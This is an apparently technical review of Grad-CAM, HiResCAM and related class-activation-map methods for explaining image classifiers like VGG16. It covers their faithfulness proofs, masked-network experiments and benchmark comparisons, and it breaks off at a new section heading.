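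Draelos and Carin proved that the result is exact for a network in which a single fully connected layer follows the last convolutional layer. In such a network the class score is

S_c = Σ_k Σ_ij w_k(i,j) · A_k(i,j) + b

with a separate weight for every cell of every channel and a constant b. The gradient with respect to A_k(i,j) is simply w_k(i,j), so

H(i,j) = Σ_k w_k(i,j) · A_k(i,j)

This is the part of the score that comes from the cell at row i and column j, and the contributions of all the cells add up to S_c − b. Draelos and Carin compare it to reading a regression. In y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the first input contributes w₁x₁, but Grad-CAM would replace both weights with their average.

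If the network has global average pooling, every w_k(i,j) equals w_k/Z, and HiResCAM gives the CAM map up to a constant factor. Selvaraju and colleagues had already proved the same for Grad-CAM, so both methods generalise CAM. But in a network without that pooling, only HiResCAM still gives each cell a value equal to its share of the score.

### Whether the guarantee covers VGG16

VGG16 ends in three fully connected layers. Draelos and Carin state that neither HiResCAM nor Grad-CAM is guaranteed to highlight only the regions a network uses if the network ends in more than one such layer. For sensitive uses, they recommend CAM on a network with global average pooling, or HiResCAM on a network with one fully connected layer.

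The proof fails because of the ReLUs between the layers, which let the effect of one cell depend on another. Suppose f is the activation for a face and u the activation for a uniform, both equal to 2, and the network computes

S = 1 − ReLU(1 − f − u)

The score is 1 when the face and the uniform are both present, stays at 1 if either disappears, and drops to 0 if both do. Because a small change in f or u has no effect, both gradients are zero, and the HiResCAM and Grad-CAM heatmaps are blank. Yet the network relies on both cues, either of which is enough to keep the score at 1.

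HiResCAM can also overstate a cell's importance. If S = ReLU(f + u − 3), the score is again 1 and both gradients are 1, so each cell gets a value of 2. Removing either cue would lower the score by only 1.

Part of the guarantee holds for any number of layers. If a conv5_3 cell cannot affect the class score, its gradients are zero and HiResCAM leaves it blank. Grad-CAM can still highlight that cell because it averages gradients across the whole map.

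### The two methods on photographs

Draelos and Carin tested both methods on PASCAL VOC 2012, the benchmark on which one of Selvaraju and colleagues' maps had missed two people's clothes. They used variants of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 that end in one fully connected layer without global average pooling, because pooling would have made the two methods' maps identical. They trained the networks on 7,087 photographs with only class labels and used another 1,449 for evaluation.

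The table gives their results for "person" in the ResNet variant. The distance is the square root of the summed squared differences between a map and the locations the network used. The overlap is between a map and the annotators' outlines, using the best cut-off for each method. For the last three rows, online workers compared the two maps side by side without knowing which was which, and could answer that there was no difference.

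| Measure for "person" | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the locations used | 1.08 | 0 |
| Overlap with the outline (percent) | 29.4 | 23.5 |
| Judged bigger (percent of answers) | 52 | 36 |
| Judged smoother or rounder (percent of answers) | 68 | 25 |
| Judged more focused on the person (percent of answers) | 65 | 22 |

The zero for HiResCAM follows from the proof, so the distance measures how far Grad-CAM departs from HiResCAM. In the same network, this distance ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for airplanes, so the value for people is towards the lower end.

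The other rows show why the fault is easy to miss. Workers usually thought Grad-CAM's map was better focused than HiResCAM's, although it was less faithful. It also matched the outlines better, with an overlap of 31.8 percent over all classes, compared with 29.1 percent for HiResCAM. Draelos and Carin suggest that averaging the gradients spreads the map beyond the locations the network used, which helps when the aim is to cover the object.

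Averaging made the map for "person" bigger more often than smaller, which is evidence against averaging as the usual cause of maps that highlight only a face. But averaging can also make a map smaller. For potted plants, workers judged the HiResCAM map bigger in 68 percent of answers. Judging by the Grad-CAM map in one example, the network seemed to have recognised a potted plant from the plant alone, but HiResCAM also highlighted other parts of the picture. Grad-CAM could similarly fail to highlight a nurse's uniform that the network used.

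Draelos and Carin also give two examples from chest scans, using a network trained to detect 83 abnormalities. For two lung abnormalities, Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs. Anyone who trusted the Grad-CAM maps would have blamed the network for an error in the maps. A highlighted face could likewise make a nurse classifier look biased when it is not.

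### A VGG16 with a blind area

Draelos and Carin argue that only a proof can show that a method is faithful to a given type of network. An experiment can still show that a method is unfaithful, if the experimenters know that part of the image has no effect on the network's output. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau built a VGG16 for such an experiment in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (2024).

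They removed the last pooling step, so the first fully connected layer receives the full 14 × 14 grid. The last convolutional layer in this version has 256 channels instead of 512. They then fixed the first fully connected layer's weights at zero for the bottom nine rows of every channel, so only the top five rows can affect the output, and trained the rest of the network on ImageNet.

Each cell has a large receptive field, so the part of the photograph that the network does not use is smaller than nine rows of cells. The fifth row of cells is centred near pixel row 72, and its cells' 196-pixel receptive fields reach down to pixel row 170. The 54 pixel rows below that, 24 percent of the image, cannot affect any class score.

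The maps came from a masked network that works reasonably well. Its top prediction was correct for 66.5 percent of ImageNet validation images, compared with 71.5 percent for the same network without the mask. Its top five predictions included the correct class for 87.0 percent of images, compared with 90.4 percent without the mask. Taimeskhanov and colleagues think the drop in accuracy was small because ImageNet photographs usually have the object in the centre.

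For the test they needed pictures in which something in the blind area would activate the same channels as the visible object. They chose 100 animal classes from ImageNet and made two sets of 100 pictures, one picture per class:

- For STACK-MIX, they joined the top 170 rows of one validation photograph to the bottom 54 rows of another photograph of the same class.
- For STACK-GEN, they had an image generator, DALL·E 3, draw one animal stacked on top of another of the same kind. They cropped the pictures so that one animal lay mostly in the blind area. These pictures have no visible seam.

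They scored each map by how much of it fell in the blind area:

μ = 100 · ‖bottom 54 rows of the map‖ / ‖whole map‖

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared values. A perfect score is 0. The scale is not a percentage of the map's area or brightness, so a reference point helps. A map with the same value everywhere would score 100 · √(54/224), or about 49.

The table gives the mean and standard deviation for every method they tested. All except Grad-CAM and HiResCAM are later variants that set the channel weights in other ways.

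| Method | STACK-MIX | STACK-GEN |
|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 ± 10.3 | 18.5 ± 10.6 |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0 ± 9.9 | 20.8 ± 9.6 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 ± 13.4 | 21.6 ± 11.6 |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8 ± 9.0 | 22.8 ± 9.0 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 ± 8.1 | 28.5 ± 7.9 |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7 ± 7.9 | 32.0 ± 7.8 |
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7 ± 19.7 | 55.8 ± 21.6 |

Grad-CAM's average score was a little under half that of a uniform map. The square of a score is the share of a map's squared intensity that falls in the blind area, which is about 5 percent for a Grad-CAM map with the average score and 24 percent for a uniform map. Most of the colour was therefore outside the blind area, but the standard deviations were large, so some maps were much worse than average.

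Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM set each channel's weight without gradients, by altering the image or removing the channel and running the network again. They still coloured the blind area about as much as Grad-CAM did. Measuring a channel's overall importance more accurately therefore does not solve the problem, which is that a single weight applies to the whole channel. Eigen-CAM builds its map from the activations without using the class score, which may be why it did no better than a uniform map.

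The test guarantees HiResCAM a perfect score because the mask makes every gradient in the bottom nine rows zero, which forces HiResCAM to leave those cells blank. The score confirms the part of HiResCAM's guarantee that holds for networks with several fully connected layers, but it does not show that HiResCAM ranks the remaining cells correctly.

### Why the blind area lights up

Taimeskhanov and colleagues also proved a theorem about a much simpler network before any training. It has one convolutional layer with V channels, a ReLU, a max-pooling step and one linear layer. The linear layer's weights are zero for the lower half of the pooled grid. All the other weights are independent random numbers from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance τ². If V is greater than 20, the expected value of the Grad-CAM map satisfies

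E[L(i,j)] ≥ ((V − 20)/√V) · √(h′w′/(16π)) · (τ²/(hw)) · ‖m‖

Here h × w is the grid size before pooling, h′ × w′ is the grid size after pooling, and m is the image patch that the cell at (i,j) covers. The right-hand side is positive unless the patch is completely black, even when the cell lies in the half that the network ignores.

In the proof, each channel weight α_k is random and equally likely to be positive or negative. For given filters, the weighted sum in a cell is therefore a Gaussian centred on zero. The ReLU sets negative values to zero, so the average becomes positive. The calculation doesn't depend on whether the cell is in the used or the unused half, so two patches with the same ‖m‖ get the same expected value wherever they are.

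This statement is weaker than it may sound, because in any one random network a given cell has about an even chance of being blank. A result for random weights is also little evidence about a trained network, although Taimeskhanov and colleagues cite research in which networks stay close to their initial weights under certain conditions. The masked VGG16 is more persuasive evidence, because the same failure occurs there after training and with three fully connected layers.

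The experiment is an extreme case, because an ordinary VGG16 has no band of weights fixed at zero, and the differences it learns between positions may be milder. It shows that Grad-CAM can highlight a region the network does not use, but not how often this happens in unmasked networks.

### The opposite error in HiResCAM

In the same experiment, HiResCAM left too much of the image blank. Its maps showed nothing from pixel row 89 down, which is 61 percent of the image, although only the bottom 24 percent cannot affect the score. The 82 rows in between can affect it through the receptive fields of the cells above them, but HiResCAM assigns all of that evidence to the positions of those cells.

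It is unclear how much evidence was displaced. Luo and colleagues found that pixels near the edge of a receptive field usually have little influence, so the lowest of these rows may hardly have mattered. But those upper cells were the masked network's only source of information about the middle of the picture, so training may have made it use their outer pixels more than usual.

Any map built from the cells of conv5_3 has this limitation, Grad-CAM included, and removing the average does nothing about it.

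### Later work

Taimeskhanov and Garreau went on to ask what an explanation method should satisfy in the first place. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, examined three common requirements:

- An input that never affects the output gets a value of zero.
- The values add up to the difference between the output and the output for a reference input.
- The explanation of a weighted sum of two models is the same weighted sum of their explanations.

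They proved that any method meeting all three requirements gives nearly the same values as multiplying each input by its gradient, provided the model is smooth and close to linear. HiResCAM does this multiplication on the activations of a convolutional layer instead of the pixels. If we treat the cells of the masked VGG16 as its inputs, Grad-CAM violates the first requirement.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau consider the first two requirements too restrictive, so they are not endorsing HiResCAM here. They warn that known faults of multiplying inputs by gradients, such as a tendency to trace edges, may carry over to every method that meets the requirements. Draelos and Carin had argued that HiResCAM avoids edge-tracing because it does not multiply anything by the raw image. Their argument is reasonable for edge-tracing, but it does not address cues that can replace each other, such as the face and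 the uniform in the example.

*On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues, 2025) places Grad-CAM among the methods that produce smooth pictures by explaining a simplified substitute for the network, which makes the explanations less faithful. This fits the crowd ratings, in which workers usually found the Grad-CAM maps smoother and rounder.

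*A Comparison of Malware Image Transformations Using Grad-CAM and Hybrid Learning Models* (2026) found that the two methods produced strikingly similar maps on MobileNetV2, a compact image classifier, and attributes this to the small 7 × 7 grid. A better explanation is that MobileNetV2 normally ends in global average pooling, which makes the two maps identical on a grid of any size. The two-cell example shows that without such pooling the maps can differ even on a much smaller grid.

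*Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) notes that modern image classifiers widely use global average pooling. Averaging the gradients at the last convolutional layer of those networks does no harm. It is still a problem in VGG16 and other networks that keep the positions separate, and in segmentation, where the output itself depends on position. *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (2026) describes a segmentation method that multiplies cell by cell, as HiResCAM does, but notes that its developers judged it only by looking at the maps.

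### What this means for a highlighted face

These results concern animals, everyday objects and people in general. Neither Draelos and Carin nor Taimeskhanov and colleagues measured how much averaging changes the maps of an ordinary VGG16 on human faces, so what follows is an inference.

Averaging does not itself favour faces, but if a channel that responds to faces has a positive weight, Grad-CAM may colour a face that played no part in the decision. For example, in a photograph of a nurse standing beside a patient in bed, VGG16 might use the face channel only in the upper rows. Only the nurse's face would then affect the "nurse" score, but Grad-CAM would give both faces the same colour if the channel responded to them equally strongly.

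A HiResCAM map uses only the activations and gradients already computed for Grad-CAM, so comparing the two takes almost no extra computation. If the patient's face disappears from the HiResCAM map, averaging produced its highlight in the Grad-CAM map. If the nurse's face remains, averaging was not the only reason Grad-CAM highlighted it. With three fully connected layers, however, we still cannot tell from the HiResCAM map how far the score would fall if the nurse's face were covered.

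## Other failures and the variants built to fix them

Researchers have found several faults in Grad-CAM besides its averaging of gradients. Most of the variants they built still add up weighted channels but set the weights differently. Changing the weights can make a face, or the clothes below it, appear or fade in the heatmap of the same photograph.

### Several objects of one class

In photographs of several dogs, Grad-CAM often highlights only some of them. In *Grad-CAM++* (2017), Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues explain this using an imaginary network with three channels, each a grid of 80 cells. The channels respond to different views of the object and are active in 15, 4 and 2 cells. The activation and gradient are both 1 in every active cell and 0 elsewhere. Grad-CAM averages each channel's gradients over all 80 cells, so the channel with the fewest active cells gets the smallest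 weight.

Grad-CAM++ uses a weighted sum of the positive gradients instead. If g_k(i,j) is the gradient of the class score in one cell, the channel weight is

w_k = Σ_ij a_k(i,j) · ReLU(g_k(i,j)), where a_k(i,j) = g_k(i,j)² / (2 · g_k(i,j)² + g_k(i,j)³ · Σ A_k)

and Σ A_k is the channel's total activation. (This leaves out a factor that is the same for all channels and disappears in scaling.) The fraction simplifies to 1 / (2 + g_k(i,j) · Σ A_k), so it reduces the weight of channels with a large total activation. The table applies both formulas to the imaginary network.

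| Active cells | Grad-CAM weight | Grad-CAM map after scaling | Grad-CAM++ weight | Grad-CAM++ map after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.19 | 1 | 0.88 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.025 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.57 |

In this example, Grad-CAM gives the strongest highlight to whatever covers the most cells, so a small face would look fainter than a large uniform. This fault therefore cannot explain maps that show only a face. It also requires the gradients to be zero wherever a channel is inactive, which is not the case in a network with global average pooling.

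Like Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ needs only one backward pass. The formula above uses only first derivatives, although *FD-CAM* (2022) objects that the higher-order derivatives in Grad-CAM++ may be unstable to compute. A more serious drawback is that Grad-CAM++ ignores negative gradients, so no channel can have a negative weight. A channel that lowers the "nurse" score in most places but raises it slightly in one will still add to the "nurse" map.

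Chattopadhyay and colleagues tested Grad-CAM++ on VGG16 by multiplying each ImageNet photograph by its map, which darkens everything the map leaves out, and running the network again. The probability of the predicted class fell by an average of 36.84 percent with Grad-CAM++ and 46.56 percent with Grad-CAM. However, the test favours Grad-CAM++ because its maps highlight more of the photograph and so leave more of it visible.

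The Grad-CAM++ paper's localisation results suggest that Grad-CAM++ and Grad-CAM highlight much the same places at different strengths. On PASCAL VOC 2012, each method was scored from 0 to 1 on how well its highlighted pixels matched the annotators' boxes. When every pixel above zero counted, Grad-CAM++ scored 0.34 and Grad-CAM 0.33. With a cut-off at 25 percent of the scaled range, the scores were 0.38 and 0.28. Much of the improvement therefore comes from making faint regions bright enough to pass the cut-off.

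### Gradients that miss a cue

A gradient measures the effect of a small change, so it can be zero even when a cue matters. This happens when the score is saturated, meaning it no longer changes with more of the same evidence. Grad-CAM avoids one form of saturation by using the class score before the softmax, which flattens out as a probability approaches 1. The ReLUs in VGG16's fully connected layers can still cause saturation.

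Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Score-CAM*, also show an example in which the gradients seem to give a head too much weight. They compared three channels for one photograph, and the one that responded to the head had the highest Grad-CAM weight (0.035, against 0.027 and 0.021). But when they kept only the region where each channel was active, the head region raised the target score least.

The example shows that a high weight for a head channel is poor evidence that the head mattered most. The weight may still be correct, because it measures the effect per unit of activation, and a channel that is active in only a few cells can have a high weight but contribute little in total.

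Score-CAM sets its weights without gradients. It enlarges each channel to the size of the photograph, scales it to between 0 and 1, and multiplies the photograph by it. The channel's weight depends on how much the network's output f for the class rises above its output for a blank image:

C_k = f(X ∘ H_k) − f(X_b)

Here X is the photograph, H_k the enlarged and scaled channel, ∘ pixel-by-pixel multiplication, and X_b the blank image. Wang and colleagues found that using raw scores as weights made the "tiger cat" map highlight a dog as well as the cat, and that a softmax fixed this. Their published algorithm applies the softmax across the channels, which makes every weight positive, so like Grad-CAM++ it cannot show that a channel counts against the class.

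Ablation-CAM, which Desai and Ramaswamy (2020), in *Ablation-CAM*, proposed, removes channels instead of keeping them. In the notation of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, the weight is the share of the class score that disappears when channel k is set to zero:

α_k = (S − S_without k) / S

Tests that keep a cue and tests that remove it can lead to opposite conclusions. The table uses the two small networks from the discussion of HiResCAM, in which a face and a uniform each have an activation of 2 and the score is 1. In this simplified example, masking the photograph affects only the intended cue.

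| | Either cue is enough: S = 1 − ReLU(1 − f − u) | Both cues are needed: S = ReLU(f + u − 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient for the face | 0 | 1 |
| Rise in the score from the face alone (as in Score-CAM) | 1 | 0 |
| Fall in the score without the face (as in Ablation-CAM) | 0 | 1 |

Score-CAM detects the face in the first network, where the gradient misses it, but finds no effect in the second. Ablation-CAM misses the face in the first network and detects it in the second, so it does not fix saturation when two cues can replace each other. *Integrated Grad-CAM* (2021) proposes a compromise that uses integrated gradients, which average the gradient over a series of steps from a blank input to the full one. In both networks, raising the two cues together from 0 to 2 gives an average gradient of 0.25 for each. Multiplying this by the activation of 2 gives each cue 0.5, an equal share of the score.

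Ablation-CAM also counts a channel's activity twice, because the fall in the score already reflects how active the channel is and the method then multiplies by the activations again. In the earlier example, a face in one cell and clothes in eight cells contribute equally to the score, so removing either channel halves the score and both get a weight of 0.5. The clothes then appear at 25 percent of the face's strength and pass the 15 percent cut-off, compared with 12.5 percent in a CAM map of the same network, solely because the rule for setting the weights is different.

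### What the extra runs cost and gain

For the 512 channels of conv5_3, Score-CAM runs VGG16 once to obtain the channels, 512 times on masked photographs, and once on the blank image. Grad-CAM needs one run and part of a backward pass.

Ablation-CAM also tests all 512 channels, but a program can store the activations of conv5_3 and rerun only the layers above it. Those layers perform about 124 million of VGG16's 15.5 billion multiplications, so all 512 tests take about as many multiplications as four full runs. A program that repeats the convolutional layers for each test does the work of 512 full runs instead.

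Wang and colleagues compared Score-CAM with the two gradient methods on VGG16. They used 2,000 ImageNet photographs for the first four measures in the table and 500 for the last, excluding any in which the object filled more than half the picture. Deletion removes the highest-ranked pixels step by step and averages the probability that remains, and insertion adds them the same way.

| Measure | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ | Score-CAM |
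|---|---|---|---|
| Average fall in probability with half the pixels hidden (percent, lower is better) | 47.8 | 45.5 | 31.5 |
| Photographs whose probability rose (percent, higher is better) | 19.6 | 18.9 | 30.6 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.357 | 0.346 | 0.386 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.089 | 0.082 | 0.077 |
| Share of the map inside the object's box (percent, higher is better) | 48.1 | 49.3 | 63.7 |

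Score-CAM does best on every measure, but the first two are computed in much the same way as its channel weights, by masking the photograph and checking the output. Its smaller gains on insertion and deletion are probably a better guide to how much more faithful its maps are.

The table is also an independent test of Grad-CAM++. In the original experiment, Grad-CAM++ beat Grad-CAM by nearly 10 points on the average fall in probability, but it did so by only 2.3 points here, where every method had to hide half the pixels. Grad-CAM did slightly better on two of the other measures.

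### Weights without a principled basis

Fu, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Axiom-based Grad-CAM*, asked why the average gradient should be the channel weight at all. They started from two requirements:

- Sensitivity: a channel's total contribution to the map, before the final ReLU, equals the fall in the class score when the channel is removed.
- Conservation: the contributions of all channels add up to the class score.

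No single weight per channel meets both requirements exactly in a network like VGG16, so they looked for the weights that come closest. In a network whose only non-linear steps are ReLUs, the class score equals the sum of every activation times its own gradient, plus a remainder from the constants in later layers. Over 1,000 photographs, this remainder was small on average in the last spatial layers of five networks, including VGG16. So was a second error term, which arises because removing one channel also changes the gradients of the others. If we ignore both, the solution is

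α_k = Σ_ij [A_k(i,j) / Σ A_k] · g_k(i,j)

The resulting method, XGrad-CAM, also averages the gradients, but it weights each cell in proportion to its activation. In the worked example with four cells, Grad-CAM gives channel 1 a weight of 0.3, while XGrad-CAM ignores the two inactive cells and gives it 0.4, the gradient in the two active ones. The weighted sums across the map then total 1.0, the same as multiplying every activation by its own gradient and adding the results, compared with 0.6 for Grad-CAM.

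With XGrad-CAM, gradients from parts of the picture without a face no longer affect the weight of a face channel in VGG16. It takes no more computation than Grad-CAM. But XGrad-CAM still applies one weight to the whole channel, so it can still highlight a patient's face even when that face has no effect on the "nurse" score. It also did no better than Grad-CAM on the VGG16 with a blind area.

### Poor maps at earlier layers

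Grad-CAM maps from earlier layers have finer grids but locate objects less well, partly because one weight per channel cannot separate the same edge on a face and on a sleeve. LayerCAM, which Jiang and colleagues introduced in 2021, gives every cell its own weight:

L(i,j) = ReLU( Σ_k ReLU(g_k(i,j)) · A_k(i,j) )

LayerCAM is HiResCAM with the negative gradients set to zero, and it also needs only one backward pass. It can dim an edge on a sleeve while keeping the same edge on a face bright. However, setting negative gradients to zero, like setting negative channel weights to zero, can make the heatmap highlight clothes that have no overall effect on the score.

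The values are also harder to interpret at earlier layers. Fu and colleagues found that the remainder from the constants is large there, so the products of activations and gradients no longer add up to roughly the class score, even before LayerCAM removes the negative gradients.

### Maps that ignore the class

Bany Muhammad and Yeasin (2020), in *Eigen-CAM*, wanted maps that still find the object when the classifier is wrong. Eigen-CAM arranges the activations of the last convolutional layer in a table, which for VGG16 has one row for each of the 196 cells and one column for each of the 512 channels. It then finds the first principal component, the single combination of channels that captures the most activity in the table. If O is the table and V₁ contains the channel weights of that combination, the map is

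L = O · V₁

This formula does not include the class, so Eigen-CAM produces the same map of a photograph for "nurse", "doctor" and "teapot". *Grad-CAM for Visualizing Attention Regions of PCA and SVM Layers* (2025) also notes that Eigen-CAM does not reflect the contribution to the class prediction. If a face produces the strongest pattern of activity in conv5_3, Eigen-CAM will highlight it whether or not the classifier uses it.

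In one test, VGG16 classified a photograph as "dogsled" with a probability of 0.543 and gave "collie" 0.133. The Eigen-CAM map highlighted the collie, which Bany Muhammad and Yeasin count as a success. The map did locate the dog, but it does not explain why VGG16 classified the photograph as "dogsled".

The Eigen-CAM paper reports a localisation error on VGG16 of 47.67 percent for Eigen-CAM and 56.51 percent for Grad-CAM. The comparison is unfair to Grad-CAM, because its figure counts every misclassified photograph as an error, while Eigen-CAM's does not require a correct class. In the experiment by Selvaraju and colleagues, VGG16's first guess was wrong for 30.38 percent of the photographs. Grad-CAM's box was right for 43.49 percent of all photographs, or 62 percent of those that VGG16 classified correctly. Eigen-CAM's box was right for 52 percent of all photographs. Correctly classified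 photographs may be easier to localise, but Eigen-CAM's claimed advantage of nine points is not established.

### Features that similar classes share

Grad-CAM explains one class at a time, so its map includes features that raise the scores of similar classes just as much. *Finer-CAM* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) shows this with two blue birds, the blue grosbeak and the grandala, which differ mainly in wing colour. For a photograph of a grosbeak, the Grad-CAM maps for the two species were nearly identical and covered mostly the body.

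Finer-CAM starts the backward pass from a difference between two class scores, S_c − γ · S_d, where d is a similar class. Gradients of a difference are differences of gradients, so the channel weight becomes

α_k = α_k(c) − γ · α_k(d)

With γ = 0, this is ordinary Grad-CAM. Zhang and colleagues use γ = 0.6 and average the weights over the three most similar classes. A program can average the three competing scores first, so one backward pass is enough.

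In the earlier example of two dog breeds, the dog's body added 4 to both the "husky" and "malamute" scores, and its face added 2 to "husky" alone. Ordinary Grad-CAM should give the body more total weight than the face, 4 against 2. With γ = 0.6 the body's total drops to 4 − 0.6 × 4 = 1.6, and with γ = 1 it drops to 0, leaving only the face. A face-only map can therefore correctly explain why the network chose "husky" over "malamute".

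For a classifier with only two classes, setting γ to 1 gives the same scaled map as computing it from the probability. With more classes, the map depends on which class the target is compared with. In a photograph of a yellow bird, Grad-CAM highlighted the neck and chest, while comparisons with three similar species highlighted the wing, the head and the back.

Zhang and colleagues tested Finer-CAM on CLIP, a network trained on images paired with text, with a linear classifier on top. They removed the highest-ranked 5 percent of pixels in each map and measured how much more the probability of the correct class fell than that of the most similar class. On a dataset of 525 bird species, the difference was 0.192 with Finer-CAM and 0.174 with Grad-CAM. They proposed this measure themselves, and it favors the pixels that Finer-CAM is designed to find. On the standard deletion measure, the two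 methods were almost equal, at 0.076 and 0.079.

### Which gains hold up

Zhang and colleagues used Grad-CAM, LayerCAM and Score-CAM as baselines in the same experiments, so the results are also a recent independent comparison of the three. The last two columns give the share of the map that fell inside the object's box.

| Method | Deletion, 525 bird species (lower is better) | Deletion, CUB-200-2011 birds (lower is better) | Deletion, cars (lower is better) | Inside the box, CUB-200-2011 birds | Inside the box, cars |
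|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.079 | 0.024 | 0.024 | 0.582 | 0.561 |
| LayerCAM | 0.071 | 0.023 | 0.023 | 0.625 | 0.581 |
| Score-CAM | 0.088 | 0.029 | 0.027 | 0.670 | 0.565 |

With CLIP, Score-CAM again placed more of its map on the object than Grad-CAM did, though the difference for cars was tiny. In the deletion test, it did worse than Grad-CAM on all three collections. CLIP is a very different network from VGG16, so this does not contradict the earlier VGG16 result, but it shows that Score-CAM's deletion advantage on VGG16 does not carry over to every network.

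LayerCAM was slightly better than Grad-CAM in every column, but these results do not show whether it makes usable maps from earlier layers, which is its main purpose.

### A map that hides the size of the score

None of these ways of setting the weights solves a problem caused by the last step, which divides the map by its largest value. Suppose one network gives "nurse" a score of S and another gives it a · S + b, where a is any positive number and b is any constant. Taking the gradient removes b, and the division removes a, so the two finished maps are identical even if one network gives "nurse" a high score and the other a very low one.

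In an extreme case, VGG16 classified an altered photograph of a boxer dog and a tiger cat as an airliner with a probability above 0.9999. The probability of "boxer" fell from 0.40 to 1.1 × 10⁻²⁰ and that of "tiger cat" from 0.1 to 6.5 × 10⁻¹⁷, yet the Grad-CAM maps for both classes still highlighted the right animals.

Selvaraju and colleagues interpret this as robustness. The maps do suggest that the last convolutional layer still responded to the animals and that the error arose mostly in the layers above it.

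Bany Muhammad and Yeasin reached a similar conclusion about the later layers by altering photographs with another method. Their Eigen-CAM maps hardly changed, but their Grad-CAM maps did, so the robustness in the airliner example may not be general. They do not state which class the Grad-CAM maps were for. If it was the new, wrong class, a faithful map should have changed.

The opposite reading is that the airliner example exposes a fault. A user who sees only the "boxer" map cannot tell whether the network gave "boxer" a probability of 0.40 or practically zero. One could reply that a map is meant to explain the score, and that a rise in the "airliner" score can push down the other probabilities without changing their scores. But the published probabilities show that this was not all that happened. The softmax formula lets us recover the differences between scores from the probabilities:

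S_airliner − S_boxer = ln(0.9999 / (1.1 × 10⁻²⁰)) ≈ 46

S_airliner − S_tiger cat = ln(0.9999 / (6.5 × 10⁻¹⁷)) ≈ 37

The "boxer" score was above the "tiger cat" score before the alteration and about nine points below it afterward. At least one of the two scores must therefore have changed by more than four points, yet both maps still highlighted their animals.

Both readings are right, but about different uses of the map. A map that survives the alteration helps someone who wants to find the dog, but it misleads someone who wants to know what the network concluded, because a bright region looks like evidence that the network recognised a boxer. Score-CAM has the same problem. Wang and colleagues present a clear "tiger cat" map from VGG16 as a success, although the network gave that class a probability of 0.2 percent.

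A "nurse" map can likewise show a bright red face when the network gives "nurse" a probability near zero. Printing the class score and probability beside the map would prevent this misunderstanding. The map's largest value before scaling is also informative. In another experiment, Selvaraju and colleagues treated a class as absent from the picture if this value was below a threshold. With this rule, Grad-CAM either pointed to the right object or correctly rejected the class in 70.58 percent of cases, compared with 60.30 percent for an older method.

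## What tests of Grad-CAM have found

Grad-CAM does well in tests of whether its maps locate the right object. Results are more mixed in tests of whether the maps match what the network used, or whether they help people predict what the network will do.

### Finding the object

In ImageNet's localisation test, a photograph counts as correct only if the network names the right class and the box around the heatmap's hot region matches the annotators' box. The table gives the percentages that Selvaraju and colleagues reported for VGG16, with one guess and with five. The rows on correct boxes show the share of fully correct photographs divided by the share that the network classified correctly.

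| | Grad-CAM on the original VGG16 | CAM on the rebuilt VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| One guess: wrong class | 30.38 | 33.40 |
| One guess: wrong class or wrong box | 56.51 | 57.20 |
| One guess: correct boxes where the class was right | 62.5 | 64.3 |
| Five guesses: wrong class | 10.89 | 12.20 |
| Five guesses: wrong class or wrong box | 46.41 | 45.14 |
| Five guesses: correct boxes where the class was right | 60.1 | 62.5 |

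Grad-CAM had the lower error with one guess because the original network classifies images better than the one retrained for CAM. When the class was right, CAM's boxes were correct slightly more often, and with five guesses CAM had the lower error overall. Grad-CAM still did well, since it nearly matched CAM without any retraining. But Choe and colleagues showed that ImageNet's boxes are fairly easy to match, using a blob in the middle of every picture.

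The pointing game tests a heatmap without boxes or cut-offs, by taking its hottest point and counting a hit if that point lies on an object of the class. Selvaraju and colleagues used a version that also gives credit for correctly rejecting an absent class, and applied it to GoogLeNet's top five predictions for each photograph. Grad-CAM scored about ten points higher than c-MWP, an older method in which units compete to pass a signal back from the class towards the image. They note that c-MWP highlighted arbitrary regions for absent classes, so some of the gap probably comes from rejecting classes rather than from pointing at objects.

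Grad-CAM did much worse on a harder task. Selvaraju and colleagues used a captioning network to make maps for single words in the captions of 1,000 photographs. The hottest point of the map lay on the right kind of object in 30.0 percent of cases.

A map's resolution also affects its pointing-game score. *Playing the network backward* (2026) repeats the pointing game after averaging every map over blocks of 16 × 16 pixels, the spacing of conv5_3 cells. The averaging alone raised the score of plain input gradients on VGG16 from 0.738 to 0.812. With all maps at the same resolution, the leading methods' scores were closer together. The CAM family was still competitive at finding objects, with Grad-CAM++ the best existing method on VGG16 and Grad-CAM among the leaders on ResNet-50.

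A hit in the pointing game is weak evidence about whether the network used a face. A point on a nurse's face and a point on her sleeve both count as hits because both lie on the nurse, regardless of which one the network used.

### Agreement with the occlusion test

Selvaraju and colleagues compared each method's maps with the results of an occlusion test. Grad-CAM had a rank correlation of 0.254, higher than c-MWP's 0.220 and CAM's 0.208. CAM's score may partly reflect the rebuilt network it used rather than the method itself.

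These correlations are low, but some of the disagreement comes from the occlusion test rather than Grad-CAM. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023) point out in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* that a blanked-out patch can still influence the network through its shape and position. A grey square that hides a face, for example, also adds a new shape to the image. The result can also depend on what replaces the covered pixels. Like Ablation-CAM, the occlusion test misses cues that can replace each other. Even so, a much higher correlation would be good evidence of faithfulness, at least for patches of that size and colour.

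Selvaraju and colleagues also tested Grad-CAM on a network that answers questions about pictures. They compared its maps with records of where people looked to answer the same questions. The correlation was 0.136 over 1,374 pairs of questions and pictures, which is better than chance. This measures whether the maps are plausible to people rather than whether they reflect what the network used, since the network may find its answer in a different part of the picture than a person would.

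### Dependence on what the network has learned

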